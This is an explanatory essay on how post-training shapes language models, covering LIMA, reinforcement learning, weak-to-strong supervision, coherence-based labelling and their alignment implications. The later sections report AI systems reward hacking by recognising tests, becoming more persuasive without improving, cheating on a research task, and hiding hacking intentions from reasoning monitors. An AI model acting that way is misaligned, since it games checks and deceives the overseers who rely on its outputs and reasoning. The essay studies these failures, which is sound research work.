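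Later evidence partly supported LIMA's hypothesis. In 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, one token at a time. The two versions mostly chose the same next token and differed largely in stylistic words such as "however" and "sure". The same year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People at first rated the imitations highly because they sounded like ChatGPT, but the models had hardly improved on tests of fact and reasoning. That result supports the hypothesis but also weakens LIMA's own evidence, since people's ratings are sensitive to the kind of polish that 1,000 demonstrations can teach.

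Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model. A trained model did better than its base model when each had one attempt at a problem. When each had many attempts and any success counted, the base model solved as many problems, and sometimes more. The training seemed to have made existing solutions more frequent without creating new ones.

What this proves depends on how many attempts are reasonable. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.02, that is 2% for one attempt and 87% for a hundred. Raising p to 0.7 is a large practical gain, though it is fair to say that the model could already produce the solution. But a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in that sense it can already produce every proof.

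The difficulty is clearest in long problems. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 55 million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The base model could usually do each step, but in practice nobody would have seen it solve the whole problem.

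Experiments have also found gains that are hard to describe as elicitation. In early 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a base model by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, without first showing it demonstrations. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a smaller model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than any human with no pretraining, using only the outcomes of games against itself. Most tasks lack Go's exact rules and easy way to determine the winner, but the example shows that scored outcomes can create ability.

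Demonstrations can also add to a model's abilities if there are enough of them. In 2024, Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores on tasks such as mathematics kept rising with the number of examples, long after the style of the answers had settled. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found the same with labels in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Methods that used no labels nearly matched training on about 2,000 correct ones. With about 30,000 examples, scores from training on correct labels rose by roughly ten percentage points, while scores from the unsupervised methods rose much less or not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs probably taught the model something new.

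LIMA's hypothesis describes the effects of a small amount of supervision well. A thousand examples can select among things a model already does, but they are too few to teach it much else. The hypothesis does not hold for post-training in general, particularly since companies began scoring enormous numbers of models' attempts at tasks.

### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

Even if supervision only draws out ability, the supervisor has to be good enough to draw out the right thing. People can check whether a short program works, but they may not be able to check a million lines written by a system that is better at programming than they are. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI devised an experiment in 2023 to study this problem in advance, with a small model standing in for the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure, which later researchers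 have adopted:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its score is the weak performance.
2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large pretrained model on those labels. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

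If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only copies its teacher gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models nearly always outperformed the models that taught them. When a model about as good as GPT-2 taught GPT-4 a set of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. The teacher's labels were often wrong, but they were right often enough to show GPT-4 which task to do, and GPT-4 could already do it. LIMA relies on the same idea, but here the demonstrator makes mistakes.

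Burns and colleagues then added a second part to the student's loss:

L = (1 − α) · ℓ(f(x), weak label) + α · ℓ(f(x), student's own best guess)

Here ℓ measures mismatch, as in self-training, and α sets how much weight the student's own predictions get. With this change, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks. The method has the usual risk that a student reinforces its own errors. It also worked much less well at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to post-training. On that task, students trained without the change recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

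Later results varied with the setting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested teachers on damaged photographs unlike those they had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of damage, the student did worse than the teacher. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that students gained more from a teacher close to their own size, which is discouraging for the hope that people can supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

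Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes attempts to train a student model of four billion weights using a teacher of half a billion. Two of the company's researchers worked on the problem for seven days and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97, close to the maximum. But the copies could measure their progress at any time, so they could try one idea after another against the same test, and Anthropic notes that they also found ways to cheat that its researchers had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

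Researchers can calculate a PGR only on tasks where people, or some other check, already supply the answers, because the ceiling requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that the large model has read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well. A system that is better than every human at a task will have had no such text to learn from.

### Labels that predict one another

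Wen and colleagues use no teacher. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a base model can easily predict from one another.

Suppose someone labels the claims 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 3 = 7 as true, false, true and false. A model that has learned some arithmetic can predict any one label from the other three with a probability of, say, 0.9. If the labels are instead true, false, false and true, they don't fit together, and the model gives each one a probability of perhaps 0.5. Adding the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities gives about −0.6 bits for the first set and −4 bits for the second, so the first set is more coherent, and we can work this out without telling the model which claims are correct.

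Labelling everything "true" would also make each label easy to guess. The full score therefore subtracts a point for every contradiction:

U = α · (sum of log p(each label | all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be true. There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds others one at a time. Each time, the model labels an example based on the existing labels, and the program repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if U rises. Early on it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues deliberately began with eight wrong labels, the results were only moderately worse.

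They then used the labels to train or prompt Llama 3 base models, and compared the results with those from other labels:

| Task | Supervised labels | Model's own labels (ICM) | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
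| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The supervised labels in the third row are the opinions of single crowd workers, and those in the other rows are the correct answers. The model did better with its own labels than with the crowd workers'.

Wen and colleagues also applied a version of ICM to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". A reward model learned from those labels, and an assistant was trained against it for 250,000 attempts. On average, the assistant scored as well as one that had learned from Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced the scores, so they measure how well the assistant suited that model rather than people.

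*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a search might work. The coherence of a set of answers is the joint probability the model assigns to them, so the model can describe a coherent set in few bits. Preferring coherent answers is like the preference for short programs in Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner, with the pretrained model in place of the programming language. The paper argues that no better starting point than the pretrained model is available in practice, because no other has learned from so much data. It classes the search as unsupervised and the full training process as semi-supervised.

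The follow-up by Shrivastava and colleagues suggests that the method is less special than it seemed. Showing the base model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correct ones. The model seems to learn from the examples what sort of question to expect, even when the labels are random. Feeding the model's predictions back to it as new examples, and removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When they ran the original program, the accuracy of its labels on the chat data rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

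They also found that the correct labels had leaked into the test on misconceptions. The rule for contradictions required answers with the same correct label to get the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers. A model that confidently labels London as wrong then has to label Rome and Moscow as wrong too. So part of the 90.9% came from supervision.

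### When the most noticeable pattern is the wrong one

In the four sums above, the true claims are also the ones with even answers. With more claims, some would have only one of these properties, and the method would have to sort by one or the other. As with the rotated axes, the method cannot determine which one people want, and it will tend to use whichever comes more readily to the base model.

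Wen and colleagues designed a test that their method, ICM, had to fail. They asked it to pick the better of two poems, having privately decided that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because a model can't work out a private taste from the poems alone. A single sentence of instruction would have solved the problem.

The more worrying cases are those in which the model finds a coherent but wrong pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In one test, the task was to judge whether political statements, already rated by fact-checkers, were correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many separate readouts. Another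 test added a character to mathematics problems who agreed with one of the solutions at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because those features are less salient to the model.

The methods also had trouble with rare cases. They had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after learning from examples of which 99% or all were safe. Random guessing would rank a pair correctly half the time, and no method without labels was right more than 75% of the time. A readout trained on labels from a different and very easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another, was right 87% of the time with a 70-billion-weight model but only 67% with an 8-billion-weight model.

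Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, and the methods were about equally confident on both. Combining labels from easy tasks with unsupervised search helped in places but not reliably. They worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has the correct answers, so nobody could tell that the method had found political opinions instead of truth.

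The base model learns what is important from text that people wrote, so what it learns often matches what people want. Parents rely on a similar match. When a father says "dog", his child takes the word to mean the animal, not its colour or the lawn. One label is enough because they both notice much the same things.

### What follows for alignment

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, but a model that gets most of its ability from unlabelled data will have abilities that no one asked for. In the example in the last row of the table above, five people who tried to tell from a blog post whether a man or a woman had written it were right 60% of the time, while a model that had only learned to predict text was right about 80% of the time after some prompting. Nobody had set out to teach it this. Predicting an author's next word is easier with some idea of who the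 author is, and learning to predict text presumably produces many other skills that developers discover only when they look for them.

A supervised model may learn its supervisor's mistakes. People prefer convincing answers, which are not always correct. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train models on difficult reading questions and programming tasks. The feedback rewarded what the people checking the answers could see, and the models became more persuasive without getting better at the tasks. The checkers accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

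Outcome scores can be exploited in the same way. A model that has to make a program pass its tests can write a correct program, or it can write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected results, which researchers call reward hacking. Unlike a child's mistake of saying "mouses", a reward hack doesn't fade, because it keeps earning a high score.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Models often state plans to reward hack openly, which can tempt developers to train them not to state them. In October 2026, Google reported that it had done this by accident in a training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as a reason why Google does not penalise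 what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, rising from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start.

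A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, a hack always passes, and the penalty is 0.8 points.

| What the model does | Average reward if the penalty falls on every hack | Average reward if it falls on hacks that the reasoning mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hacks and says so | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hacks and doesn't say so | 0.2 | 1.0 |

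Honest attempts get the highest reward when every hack is penalized, but silent hacking gets the highest reward by a wide margin when mentions of hacking are penalized instead. Reinforcement learning makes whichever behavior gets the highest reward more common. However, penalizing every hack requires a way to detect silent hacks, while penalizing mentions requires only a search for certain words.

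Google also compared the run with a similar one in which the part of training that gave the penalty could no longer access the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty suppressed them. However, it was one small run and not part of any model that Google released. The published comparison also covers mentions of hacking, not the number of hacks. Hacking might have increased without the penalty. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar result in 2025. They penalised a model whenever a monitor detected an intention to hack in its reasoning, and the model learned to hide the intention while continuing to hack.

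Scoring reasoning can still be useful. Uesato and colleagues improved reasoning by scoring its steps, which were what they wanted to improve. In Google's run, the reasoning was useful as evidence about something else, and training on it spoiled that evidence. Developers still mostly have to guess which pressures a training signal will create. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes measuring how much each pressure in reinforcement learning contributes when a trait becomes more common.

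### How far the infant comparison helps

The infant studies are most relevant to the timing of supervision, since early names seemed to help two-year-olds more than late ones. A language model normally gets its first feedback after trillions of tokens, including much text that nobody would want it to imitate, and post-training then has to suppress habits formed in pretraining. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues gave feedback during pretraining instead. A program scored each piece of text and marked it as acceptable or not, and the model learned to predict the text together with the marks. When asked for acceptable text, it produced offensive material up to ten times less often than a model with ordinary pretraining. It also did better than a model that got the same feedback only afterwards. The models were small and the program's marks could have been wrong, but the result agrees with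 what the studies of children suggest.

Like a toddler who needs only a few names, LIMA probably needed only a thousand demonstrations because earlier learning had already put similar things close together. Canavan and colleagues' results are a warning of the same kind as the studies of people who practised with the wrong rule.

Language models train on far more language than children hear, which limits the comparison between them. Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens come to about 1.5 trillion words, which by the BabyLM organisers' estimate is as many as 15,000 children together hear by their early teens. Much of the help that adults give, such as naming a bucket while the child looks at it, makes scarce examples more useful. A model with thousands of examples of most things needs this help less, so its failure to benefit from baby talk or from a careful order of texts is weak evidence about whether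 children benefit.

A child gets sights, names, smiles and corrections together from the first weeks, and each affects what she notices next. Engineers instead train AI systems in stages, finishing one before starting another. Dupoux and colleagues point out that a model learns essentially nothing more once it is in use, and their proposed System M is meant to change that.

Parents know far more than their children about nearly everything they teach them, but in weak-to-strong experiments the teacher knows less than the pupil. No finding about infants shows how a pupil should learn from someone who understands the subject less well.

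A model in pretraining also has no body to test its guesses with and no one who responds to it. Reinforcement learning supplies some of what is missing. A coding agent acts on a computer, sees the result at once and can try again, much as a toddler does with a light switch. The tests used to score it provide feedback as promptly and dependably as the parents in the babbling experiments. But a parent who finds that a child has tidied a room by pushing all the toys under the bed can see what went wrong and say so, whereas a set of tests gives the same score to a correct program and to one that passes by recognising the tests.
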